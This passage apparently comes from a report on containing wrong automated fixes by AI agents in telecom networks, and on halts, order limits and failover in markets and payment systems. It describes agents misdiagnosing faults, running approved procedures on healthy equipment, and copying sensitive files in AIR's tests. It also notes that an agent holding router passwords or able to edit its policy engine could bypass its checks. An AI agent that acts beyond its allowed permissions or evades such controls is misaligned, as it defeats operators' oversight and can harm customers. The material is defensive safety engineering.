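The template sets no thresholds, so the operator still has to decide how much spare capacity or what success rate is enough. It is also an untested proposal. Of the 13 operational systems the survey examined, five could propose changes or make limited ones. None of the 13 had been tested on the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

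### Approving changes, procedures or agents

An operator with a list of tiers still has to choose whether its staff approve each important change, the procedure behind it, or the agent itself once it has a good record. All three approaches have to allow for agents that overstate their confidence and for faults nobody has seen before.

An agent's confidence is well calibrated if about 95% of the repairs it rates as 95% certain are right. Suppose an agent rates the wide action from the worked example at 99.5%. Based on that rating, approval would save only 15,000 customer-minutes, less than waiting for it would lose, so the action would run at once. If such repairs are right only 90% of the time, approval would save 300,000 customer-minutes, ten times what waiting would lose.

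Deutsche Telekom keeps human approval for critical changes, as Tomás reports, but leaves much else to its agents. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025) describes a talk in which Ahmed Hafez, who is responsible for the company's network strategy, said it was happy to let agents decide on most actions. The company can reduce the risk by giving an agent a finite list of safe actions, while staff review the results and can stop the agent at any time.

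This arrangement protects well against overconfidence if the company defines a critical change by the equipment and the number of customers involved, because an agent then needs approval for such a change however confident it is. If the agent judges for itself whether a change is critical, the same overconfidence can affect both the diagnosis and the classification.

An action on the safe list can become unsafe during an unfamiliar fault. Amazon Redshift could safely replace machines whose credentials had expired until an outage left the region short of new machines. Such an action would not look critical, so no engineer would review it beforehand. When an engineer does review a change, they can apply knowledge that isn't in any system, but the review causes a delay even when the agent is right.

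In a project described in TM Forum's *Agents that understand telecom. Trusted autonomy for production*, the operator approves its procedures in advance and registers them as playbooks that software can execute. Agents from different vendors then carry out the playbooks "rather than inventing behavior". People supervise the agents, and the operator remains accountable. Based on a demonstration rather than a live network, the project team estimates that removing handovers between people could cut repair times by up to 80%.

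Approving a playbook in advance removes the wait for approval during an incident. Reviewers can also spend a day on it and try it on test equipment, so they should catch more mistakes than an engineer woken at night to approve a fix. But they approve it for typical conditions and can't foresee everything that will be happening when it runs, such as a contractor working on the backup route. Any error they miss will recur every time an agent uses the playbook.

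An overconfident agent can still do harm here, because it chooses which playbook to run. If it misidentifies the faulty router, it will run an approved procedure on healthy equipment. Each playbook should therefore begin with conditions that conventional software can verify, such as packet loss on the router to be restarted.

A fault that nobody has seen before has no playbook, so the safe response is to stop and call an engineer. But the agent may instead pick the playbook that seems closest. The agents in SREGym often settled on the first plausible problem they found, so an operator can't assume that an agent will recognise an unfamiliar fault. Strict entry conditions would also reduce this risk. Limiting an agent to playbooks removes much of the flexibility that was the reason for using it, though it can still investigate freely and suggest a new playbook for people to approve.

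NGMN would start a system capable of Level 4 operation under human supervision and give it more autonomy as trust in it grew. Each agent would have a score based on measures such as the accuracy of its decisions and the success rate of its changes, with older results counting for less. The agent would get wider access as its score passed set thresholds.

This is the only one of the three approaches that can detect poor calibration, because it compares what agents do with what happens afterwards. Each type of action needs its own comparison. Suppose an agent performs 9,900 port restarts, all correctly, and 100 core failovers, 60 of them correctly. Its overall success rate is 99.6%, which is above the 0.99 required for the wide action. With a single score, its record on restarts would qualify it to perform failovers, even though it gets two in five of them wrong.

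An agent's past results may also stop being a reliable guide once the agent or its network changes. NGMN wants each agent to keep a stable identity so that its history stays attached to it, but warns that an agent that passed certification may no longer pass after it has learned and adapted. Replacing the underlying language model or moving the agent to another network raises the same problem. According to Geelen, Deutsche Telekom is extending the RAN Guardian from Germany to the Czech Republic and Croatia. Its German results may not hold there if the equipment or settings differ. After any such change, an operator could return the agent to supervised operation until it has new results. NGMN acknowledges that the industry is still debating how to measure and certify trustworthiness.

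Past results don't cover faults that have never occurred, and good results on familiar faults may even make the operator less cautious when an unfamiliar one arrives. For an unfamiliar fault, the operator can ask whether the action would be harmless if the diagnosis were wrong. Moving traffic off the line card stops the packet loss whether the cause is faulty memory or a bug in the card's software, and it does no damage if the second route has enough capacity. Restoring an old software version on every router helps only if the current version caused the fault. An agent could reasonably move the traffic without approval, while an engineer decides whether to restore the old software.

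## How can a wrong corrective action be contained?

Suppose the line card in the earlier example is healthy and a bug in the neighbouring router is causing the packet loss. An AI agent misdiagnoses the card as faulty and proposes moving its 40 gigabits a second of traffic to the second route. That won't fix the bug, and if the second route fills up, customers will have two faults instead of one. Thresholds and reviewers will miss some proposals like this, so the operator also needs ways to limit the harm such proposals cause.

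### Conditions that must always hold

One safeguard is an invariant, a condition that no action may break. Here it could be the operator's 90-gigabit limit, which conventional software checks before allowing the change. If the second route carries 45 gigabits a second, the mistaken move goes ahead, which is useless but does little harm. If it carries 60, the move would bring it to 100, so the software blocks the move. The check works even though the diagnosis is wrong, because it doesn't depend on the reason for the change.

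Two early systems of this kind came from work on Microsoft's data centres. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the first, Statesman. Several programs controlled the same network, and actions that were safe separately could be dangerous together. If two switches connect a group of racks to the rest of the network, one program might take the first switch down for an upgrade just as another disables the second because of a fault. Under Statesman, each program submits a proposed network state instead of changing the network directly. A checker merges the proposals and rejects any that would break an invariant on connectivity or capacity. Separate software then makes the changes.

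*Understanding and Mitigating Packet Corruption in Data Center Networks* (Zhuo, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2017) presents the second, CorrOpt, which is designed for links that corrupt packets. Disabling such a link reduces spare capacity, and a local check like Azure's can miss the combined effect of disabling several. Suppose a rack switch links to four middle switches, and each of those has four links upwards, so the rack has 16 paths out. A local rule lets every switch disable one link in four. If the rack switch disables one link, 12 paths remain. If the three middle switches it still uses each disable one too, nine remain. The rack then has only 56% of its original paths, even though each of these switches has kept 75% of its links.

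CorrOpt counts the paths left to each rack across the whole network before it disables a link. When a repaired link returns, it recalculates which of the remaining bad links it can disable. Zhuo and colleagues estimated that this would reduce corruption losses by three to six orders of magnitude compared with existing methods.

An invariant can rule out dangerous actions, but several safe ones may remain. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking*, the 2025 paper that describes Azure's local link check, proposes a system called SWARM for choosing among them. SWARM estimates how each option would affect the speed of users' transfers. The options include disabling the faulty link, re-enabling one that is already off, spreading traffic differently and doing nothing. If a link loses very few packets and the other routes are nearly full, leaving it on may be best for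 users. On past incidents from a large cloud provider, SWARM's choices improved transfer times by orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods. But SWARM relies on the agent's diagnosis, so if the agent identifies the wrong link, SWARM will rank remedies for the wrong fault.

### Trying the change on a digital twin

NGMN recommends testing an agent's proposals on a digital twin, a model of the network, before applying them to the live network. The software raises the metric in the model, recalculates the routes, and checks for overloaded links and lost connections. This can reveal side effects that no invariant covers, such as traffic from another town also switching to the second route.

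A simpler trial checks whether the live system would accept a command, without carrying it out. Kubernetes calls this a "dry run", and in *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) instruct their repair agent to use it where possible. A dry run can catch errors in a command, but a valid command can still be the wrong repair. In one test, databases couldn't start because a storage setting had disappeared. The dry run caught an invalid option in the agent's first attempt to recreate the setting. Kubernetes accepted the corrected command, but when the agent checked, the database it was working on still had no storage.

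A full twin is also limited by what its builders know. If Optus had built one from its engineers' knowledge of the network, it would have left out the router limit they didn't know about. A twin running the routers' real software and settings would have included the limit, but the limit would have shown up only if someone had sent the twin a flood of addresses. A model of routers and links also leaves out customers, so it wouldn't have predicted the rush of phones that followed AT&T's protect mode. A twin can also miss failures that depend on timing. The AWS failure required one program to be unusually slow while another was cleaning up, so a trial with both at normal speed would have passed.

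An operator can find some of these gaps by comparing the twin's predictions with what happens after real changes. If the twin predicted 85 gigabits on the second route and the route carried 93, engineers should find out why before relying on the twin for a larger change.

### Limits while the action runs

A change that passes every check may still be wrong, so the operator can apply it to a small part of the network first. Suppose an agent is about to restore an old software version on 200 routers. It could start with two, then 20, then the rest, and stop if anything gets worse. The pause between stages has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. If the old version crashes after 40 minutes and the stages are ten minutes apart, all 200 routers will have it before the first one fails.

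Staging won't help if the harm comes from many separate actions. Suppose a monitoring bug makes 1,000 healthy line cards look faulty, and the software disables one every two seconds. All of them would be disabled in about 33 minutes. With a limit of five an hour in each of ten regions, the software would disable 50 in the first hour, and engineers would have time to notice. The limit has to count actions across the whole network as well as on each device. Each of Optus's routers needed to disconnect only once to bring the network down, so a limit per router would have made no difference.

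A rate limit also delays good repairs. After a power cut, 300 cards may need a restart. When the software reaches its limit, it should alert an engineer, who can raise the limit after confirming that the faults are real.

Two correct programs can also undo each other's work. NGMN's example is a conflict between performance and energy saving. One program might switch off a frequency band at a quiet site, and another might switch it back on because a neighbouring site is filling up. NGMN would let agents settle minor conflicts among themselves, but send risky or cross-domain ones to a higher-level agent or an agreed governance process.

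A lock stops two programs from changing the same equipment at once. It needs an expiry time, because otherwise a program that crashed while holding it would block all later repairs. But a slow program may resume after its lock has expired and overwrite another program's newer change. To prevent this, the operator can number the locks in order and have each device refuse any command whose lock number is lower than the highest it has received. A similar check on AWS's DNS records would have stopped the slow Enactor from overwriting the newer plan.

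Locks don't stop the energy and congestion programs from repeatedly undoing each other's changes. To prevent that, the operator has to give one program priority or set a minimum time before either may reverse the other's change.

### Separating diagnosis from repair

An agent that can edit these limits isn't really subject to them, so the policy engine should run under an account that the agent can't use. The network equipment should accept changes only through the engine, because an agent that holds a router's password could otherwise bypass it.

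NGMN proposes adding checks before and after the policy engine. The first examines the request for safety and validity. The second examines the final command before it reaches the live network, because a language model can invent commands. NGMN would also grant each permission only when a task needs it and let it expire soon afterwards.

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into roles with different permissions. An Observer decides what to do next but can't run any commands. A Probe runs read-only diagnostic commands. An Executor makes repairs using only commands on an approved list, and it can ask for one last diagnostic check before it acts. A Compressor summarises the raw output for the Observer.

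The researchers tested AOI on 86 AIOpsLab tasks, of which 13 required a repair. The table compares AOI with Stratus, the agent from *STRATUS*, and with the benchmark's own simpler agent.

| Model | System | All tasks | Repair tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Stratus | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | Stratus | 22.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | AOI | 38.6% | 23.1% |
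| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Benchmark's agent | 57.0% | 76.9% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise a higher figure of 66.3% for AOI with Qwen3-14B, which counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds. An operator can't make five attempts on a live network and keep only the best, so the average of 38.6% is more relevant.

The AOI paper attributes much of the improvement to separating roles, which makes the agent gather evidence before it changes anything. But AOI also handles memory and long outputs differently from Stratus, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separation. The best repair result came from a stronger model in the simpler agent. These scores measure how often a system succeeded, not how much damage it did when it failed, and limiting that damage is the main reason to restrict an agent's permissions. Even with AOI's restrictions, the Executor could run an approved command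 on the wrong device.

### A change that reverses itself

A wrong change can cut off the software that made it. If the agent's new routing metric sends its management traffic down a dead route, the agent can no longer reach the router to restore the old value.

NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment (current version published by the IETF in 2011), has an optional feature called a confirmed commit that can undo a wrong change. The agent sends the change with a time limit, ten minutes by default. The router applies the change, then automatically restores the previous configuration unless it receives a confirmation in time. It also restores the previous configuration if it restarts before the confirmation, or if the agent's session ends before then and the agent hadn't asked for the change to outlast the session.

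For the line card, the agent could set a two-minute limit for confirming the change and read the counters on both routes during that time. But a confirmation doesn't prove that the change worked. An agent that is wrong about the fault may also be wrong about the repair, so conventional software, rather than the agent, should confirm the change, and only if both routes are healthy.

The rollback can also remove changes that an engineer makes to other settings on the router during those two minutes, so the standard recommends locking a shared configuration first. Because each router runs its own timer, a change that spans several routers may revert on some and stay on others.

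### Stratus and the no-regression rule

Chen and colleagues designed Stratus to reverse whole sequences of changes. One of its agents detects faults, a second diagnoses them, a third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes repairs that fail. Under its safety rule, transactional no-regression, Stratus either keeps a whole repair attempt or reverses all of it.

The rule needs a measure of how bad the fault is. Stratus adds up the number of alerts (A), broken service commitments (V) and unhealthy machines (L), each multiplied by a weight:

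severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Before attempting a repair, Stratus records the state of the system. It keeps the repair if severity is no higher afterwards, and otherwise restores the recorded state. A total crash counts as infinite severity. The table combines two of the paper's examples into one sequence, in which the agent stops a program, installs a new version and restarts it.

| Step | Severity |
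|---|---|
| Stratus finds the fault | 15 |
| First attempt, with a faulty version | Rises to 24, ends at 30 |
| Undo | Back to 15 |
| Second attempt, with a working version | Rises to 22, ends at 11 |
| Stratus keeps the repair | 11 |

Stratus records each change it makes and the state before it, and undoes an attempt by reversing the latest change first. In the paper's example, the agent deletes a pod (a running copy of a program), then changes the program's settings twice. About three minutes after the last change, the undo agent reverses the second settings change, then the first, and then restores the pod, all within 20 seconds. Reversing the settings changes in the opposite order would leave the program with the settings it had between them.

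If Stratus reverses every attempt that made things worse, severity between attempts can never rise above its starting level. Chen and colleagues prove this under three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system. A lock enforces this among Stratus's own agents.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly. Stratus blocks actions it can't reverse, or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.
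- An attempt has a maximum length, which Chen and colleagues set at 20 commands.

The first assumption would be hard to meet in a telecom network, where engineers and other automation change the same equipment without using Stratus's lock. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is also difficult, especially for an application's own data and for effects outside the system.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the time between attempts. The severity during an attempt, which the paper calls "hidden", is hidden only from the other agents. In the example, customers experience a severity of 30 until the undo finishes.

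The total severity can also fall when a repair does more harm than good. With equal weights, a system with ten alerts and two broken commitments has a severity of 12. If a repair clears five alerts but breaks two more commitments, the severity falls to nine and Stratus keeps the change. It should reverse the change if one of those two commitments covers emergency calls. An operator could ensure this by adding an invariant for emergency calls, so that no reduction in alerts can offset losing them.

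### What undo added in the tests

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and the 18 in ITBench. It solved 69.2% of the AIOpsLab problems, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent, and 50.0% of the ITBench problems, compared with 9.2%. They also tested it with some features removed.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
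| Several attempts, no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Several attempts, with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, retries alone solved one extra problem, and adding undo solved six more. The number of problems is small, but a plausible explanation is that without undo, each new attempt has to deal with both the original fault and the damage from the last repair. Undo didn't change the success rate on ITBench, where restarts alone can pass eight of the problems. ITBench's grading may also have missed the harmful side effects that undo is meant to remove.

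Stratus checks whether a repair has worked using alerts, the health of the programs and the responses to test requests. In one problem, a program was running the wrong executable file. Every pod looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so Stratus kept looking. After it corrected the file, all 120 requests succeeded.

The retries would take up valuable time on a live network. Stratus retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times on more than 30%. It spent 22 to 35 minutes on each of the four problems it failed to solve. An operator could allow fewer attempts and call an engineer after the second failure.

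### Detecting an incident after the action

The severity score covers only general signs of trouble. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) instead uses rules for particular kinds of harm.

After each step, the agent checks whether the rule for the tool it just used applies. One rule, for example, covers copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If the agent has done this, it deletes the copy (containment), confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed (recovery) and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

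Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent, none of which managed a network. The totals below are the sums of their results by category.

| Type of agent | Harmful incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 |
| Handles household objects | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

AIR's repair steps worked in all 122 of the coding agent's incidents that the researchers considered repairable. The number of repairs was low because the other 445 incidents were, in their judgment, impossible to reverse, for example when the agent had already posted a sensitive file online. AIR's reported repair rate of over 90% excludes these incidents.

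AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, though it made them take 40% to 44% longer. When something went wrong, detection and repair took about 17 seconds on average for the coding agent and 38 for the browser agent. That delay would be acceptable for a mistaken traffic shift, but not for an action that disconnects every phone in three seconds.

The agent that caused the incident also decides whether one has occurred. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a separate check. A network operator can often avoid the problem by having conventional software read the packet counters.

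### What a rollback can't restore

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) cites a theory that sorts actions into four grades by how far they can be reversed. Repeating an idempotent action, such as setting a metric to 50, has no further effect. A reversible action has an exact opposite. A compensable action has no exact opposite, but another action can make up for it, as a refund does for a wrong charge. Actions in the fourth grade are irreversible.

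A failover can lose data even if the operator later switches back. If the standby is five seconds behind when the main site fails, it won't have the main site's last five seconds of records. The standby then accepts new records, so returning to the main site means merging two sets of records that may conflict. In a payment system, some of those records may be transfers that no one can legally revoke.

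Restoring service doesn't help a person whose emergency call failed ten minutes earlier. The operator can trace the caller and ask the police to check on them, but the delay has already happened. Safeguards for these calls therefore have to work before or during the corrective action.

The network may also have changed since the agent acted. Suppose the agent moves traffic off a link at 3:00, and an engineer sends other traffic over that link at 3:05. If the agent reverses its move at 3:10, the link may overload. Before a rollback, the software should repeat the capacity check it made before the original change.

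Rollback is harder still when one repair touches several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes agents that edit files, write to a database and call a web service in a single task. Each system keeps its own history, if any, and undoing one agent's changes must not undo another's. The paper proposes attaching one identifier to every change in a task. The software could then find all the changes, restore earlier versions where they exist and make new changes to offset the rest. The paper does not settle when the software should roll back a half-finished task and when it should let the agent repair it.

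### Last resorts

Engineers need a kill switch to stop an agent that keeps making harmful changes. NGMN wants people to be able to trigger the switch by hand, and software to trigger it when the agent crosses a set limit. NGMN also requires an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves the logs.

An abrupt stop could leave a repair half done. If an agent has emptied one link to make room for traffic from another and stops before moving that traffic, the emptied link sits unused. In an orderly shutdown, the policy engine would first reject new actions. It would then finish or reverse the current one, release the agent's locks, cancel its permissions and give engineers a list of unfinished work. The engine should carry out these steps itself because a malfunctioning agent may not shut down properly.

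The operator also has to decide which automatic actions the switch stops. A switch that stops all of them would prevent a disconnected base station from automatically releasing its phones to other networks. A separate switch for each agent or type of action avoids this. Engineers need to be ready to take over the agent's work, since faults will still occur while it is off.

When the controlling software stops, equipment can keep following its last good instructions, as Google's did for a few minutes in 2019. This works only while the network stays roughly the same. If a fibre breaks, routers with outdated instructions may keep sending traffic into it. An operator should measure how long its equipment can safely run this way and compare that with how long engineers need to restore control.

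Engineers also need a way to reach the routers without relying on the network they are repairing. This is usually a separate management network with its own links to the routers' control ports. Those links might use another operator's mobile service. The login servers, the name servers and the phones engineers use to call one another also have to be separate, because the management network can be useless if any of them fails along with the main network.

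### Safeguards that fail together

Before its outage in October 2021, Facebook had both a tool to block dangerous commands and a separate management network. By the company's account, a bug in the tool let through the command that disconnected its data centres, and the management network went down too. Losing its name servers also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers normally used. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them.

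Undo records can be lost when the agent crashes. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* describes an agent system called DeepSeek Harness, which keeps its recovery records in the same process as the agent. In the paper's fault test, the system lost every session that the fault hit. An operator should store the old configuration on the router itself or on a separate server, so that it survives if the agent crashes.

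Checks can also fail together when they rely on the same bad data. If a broken counter reports 45 gigabits on the second route when the true load is 60, the agent, the policy engine and the digital twin will all approve the move. Another check that reads the same counter won't help, but the policy engine could compare the reading with one from the router at the other end of the link and refuse the move if the two disagree.

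## When may markets and payment systems halt or switch over automatically?

A telecom operator can usually undo a wrong routing change, but a payment system usually can't reverse a mistaken payment after settling it. Once a payment is final, neither the sender nor the operator can revoke it, even if the sender goes bankrupt an hour later. This rule, called settlement finality, lets a bank safely lend out €10 million a minute after receiving it. Correcting a mistaken payment requires the recipient to make a new payment in return, and the recipient may refuse or may have already spent the money.

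A standby that lacks the main site's last few records is a more serious problem when payments are final. Suppose the main site settles a payment of €10 million but fails before confirming it or copying it to the standby. If the bank sends the payment again, the standby settles it too, so the same debt is paid twice and both payments are final. A unique number on each payment lets the operator spot the duplicate later. The operator can prevent the problem by copying each payment to the standby before confirming it, but this slows every payment, especially if the sites are far apart.

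Halting a market has the side effect of helping some people at the expense of others. An investor who needs cash that day can't sell, while a professional trader may be able to sell a related contract on another exchange. The halt can also move prices elsewhere, since traders in related securities no longer know what the halted one is worth.

### A five-second pause

Many traders leave stop orders with an exchange, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. These sales can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off more sales. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) has a control called Stop Logic to interrupt such a cascade in futures, which are contracts to trade something at an agreed price on a later date. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, describe how it works:

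1. The software checks whether waiting stop orders would carry the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, the range in 2010 was six index points in either direction.
2. If they would, all trading in that contract stops for 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the contract. The E-mini's pause was five seconds.
3. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order trades.
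4. An auction sets a new starting price, and normal trading resumes.

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as volume rose. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, the buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. Stop Logic paused trading at 2:45:28 p.m. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

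The fast traders who normally buy from a hurried seller and soon sell again couldn't absorb so many contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000. The price could recover only when other buyers arrived, and a pause gives them time to arrive. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with this effect, but CME was praising its own control, and one case can't show what would have happened without it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that advised the US regulators also thought the pause had worked well, though its members worried that five seconds might be too short after major news.

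The pause applied only to CME's own contract, and many individual shares kept falling. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which helped investors who had sold for pennies but hurt anyone who had bought the shares and already resold them.

### Price bands for every share

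The US exchanges then developed a plan, called limit up-limit down, to prevent such trades. It began as a pilot in April 2013. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made it permanent in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

The plan forbids trades too far above or below a share's reference price, which is roughly its average price over the last five minutes. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) gives the limits as 5% either way for the most important shares and 10% for most others. Low-priced shares have wider limits.

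If the reference price is $100 and the limit is 5%, the share can trade between $95 and $105. If sellers lower their offers to $95 and nobody buys, the share enters a "limit state". If that lasts for 15 seconds, the exchange where the company has its main listing must declare a pause on every trading venue, as the SEC explains. After five minutes, that exchange tries to reopen trading with an auction.

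The 15-second wait filters out limit states that end on their own. More than 90% end within five seconds, according to the SEC. Network software could likewise recheck a fault after a few seconds before taking a disruptive action, as long as the fault isn't spreading.

### More than a thousand halts in a day

The limit up-limit down plan faced its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when share prices were falling steeply before the market opened. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was down more than 5% and the E-mini had reached its own 5% limit. The plan then caused 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

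More than 80% of the halts involved exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half the shares that the ETFs held. The delays made the baskets hard to value, which helped push the ETFs' prices down far enough to trigger the halts. The delays can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed shares also swung sharply.

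Gerig and Murphy, who worked for the SEC, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused that day. In a sample of 926, the ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and those that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely as those that lost the fewest. The strongest predictor was how closely an ETF normally followed the S&P 500. The quarter that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. Similar funds hit their limits together because the same cause affected them and they followed the same rule, as happened with Optus's routers.

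These figures show which funds paused but don't measure whether the pauses did harm. Some people in the industry thought they did, and argued that supply and demand would work better with fewer halts. The exchanges focused on repeated pauses in the same security. If the main exchange hadn't reopened a security within ten minutes, other venues could start trading it without the auction price. A poor first price could then set the new limits at the wrong level and lead to another pause.

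The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) sets out the remedy. Other venues must now wait for the main exchange to resume trading, however long it takes, unless it has a technical failure. In that case, they can resume after at least ten minutes, and the price limits are then three times as wide for the first 30 seconds. The main exchanges also changed their auctions to accept a wider range of prices each time an auction is extended. These changes took effect in November 2017. By 2019, the exchanges reported stable reopenings, including in the volatile weeks of February 2018, but there had been no day like 24 August to test the new rules.

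The limits also caused problems because they were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and then narrowed suddenly at 9:45 a.m. More than 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes. In 2019, the SEC approved using the narrower limits from the start of the day. The exchanges' data implied that this could raise the number of stocks entering a limit state at the open from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, though the exchanges expected traders to adapt. The SEC accepted the risk because the wide limits had let through many mistaken trades. No width is right for every day, because limits narrow enough to block absurd prices can also stop the market from finding a correct one.

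On balance, the evidence favours the plan. Using some methods, SEC economists found that it reduced brief, extreme price swings compared with the simpler pauses it replaced. Another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares, but it covered a period when faulty opening prices were causing needless pauses, a defect the exchanges later corrected.

### Limits on a firm's own orders

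A trading pause protects the market from a bad price, whatever caused it. Regulators also require trading firms to control their own software, so that a faulty program can't flood the market with orders.

The US SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the rule requires a broker to have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

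The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires a firm to limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. If a strategy trades more than a set number of times in a row, the software must disable it until a designated employee switches it back on. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue.

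These controls act in sequence. When a trading program creates an order, separate software checks it against the limits just before it leaves the firm and rejects it if it breaks any of them. If the program keeps producing bad orders, the kill switch blocks new ones and cancels those still waiting to be filled.

The kill switch can't undo completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever the program bought. An abrupt stop can also do harm, as it can during a network repair. For example, the program may have bought shares but not yet sold the futures contract that would protect the firm if the share price fell.

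### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had neither an effective limit nor a plan for switching its software off. Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but never deleted it. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares it ordered. In 2005, engineers moved the counter without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

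In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the flag (an on-off marker in each order) that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it did not detect when it had bought enough.

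Engineers then tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code and did an ordinary rollback on the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well, which made the losses worse. Before any rollback, automatic or manual, an operator needs to know that the old version is safe with the data it will receive now.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

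A simple automatic limit would have stopped this almost at once. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, the router added about $2.5 million a second and would have exceeded the limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the position growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

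The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without one, they kept looking for the cause while the router sent millions of orders. An engineer who can cut off a major business needs to know in advance that the firm will support the decision. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

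Knight had already received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Switching to a standby site

Pausing a market or blocking an order takes one decision. Failover between sites takes several steps, and each can go wrong:

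1. Monitoring software stops receiving signals from the main site.
2. The operator or its software confirms that the main site has really failed, then cuts it off so that both sites can't accept transactions at once.
3. The standby brings its records up to date, and staff look for missing or duplicate transactions.
4. Banks or brokers connect to the standby and compare their own records with it.
5. The service reopens.

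Under international standards for payment systems and other financial infrastructure, critical systems should be able to resume within two hours of a disruption, which leaves little time for diagnosis.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange's failure on 1 October 2020 began with a failed automatic switchover. Shortly after 7 a.m., a memory fault disabled a storage device in the trading system, and a wrong setting prevented a second device from taking over. The supplier's manual had described the setting incorrectly, and the exchange hadn't tested what the equipment did after this kind of fault.

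Staff later forced the switch by hand, but brokers had already sent orders for the day. Restarting the system would have wiped out those orders at the exchange while some brokers' systems still treated them as live. The exchange had no agreed procedure for this, and after consulting brokers it stayed closed all day. A working failover would have prevented the problem, and agreed rules might have allowed trading that afternoon. The exchange later worked with brokers on rules for reopening.

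On 27 February 2025, T2, the system that settles large euro payments between banks, stopped working for much of the day, and some people received pensions and benefits late. The European Central Bank traced the outage to faulty hardware, but staff had first suspected the database and so delayed the switch to standby equipment. They had some reason to hesitate, because a standby copies its database from the main system and may copy the damage too. Automatic failover would have been right for the hardware fault but might have been useless or harmful for the database fault they suspected.

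In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago made the equipment overheat, and CME stopped trading in futures and options for more than ten hours. CME had a working backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because early information suggested that the repair would be quick.

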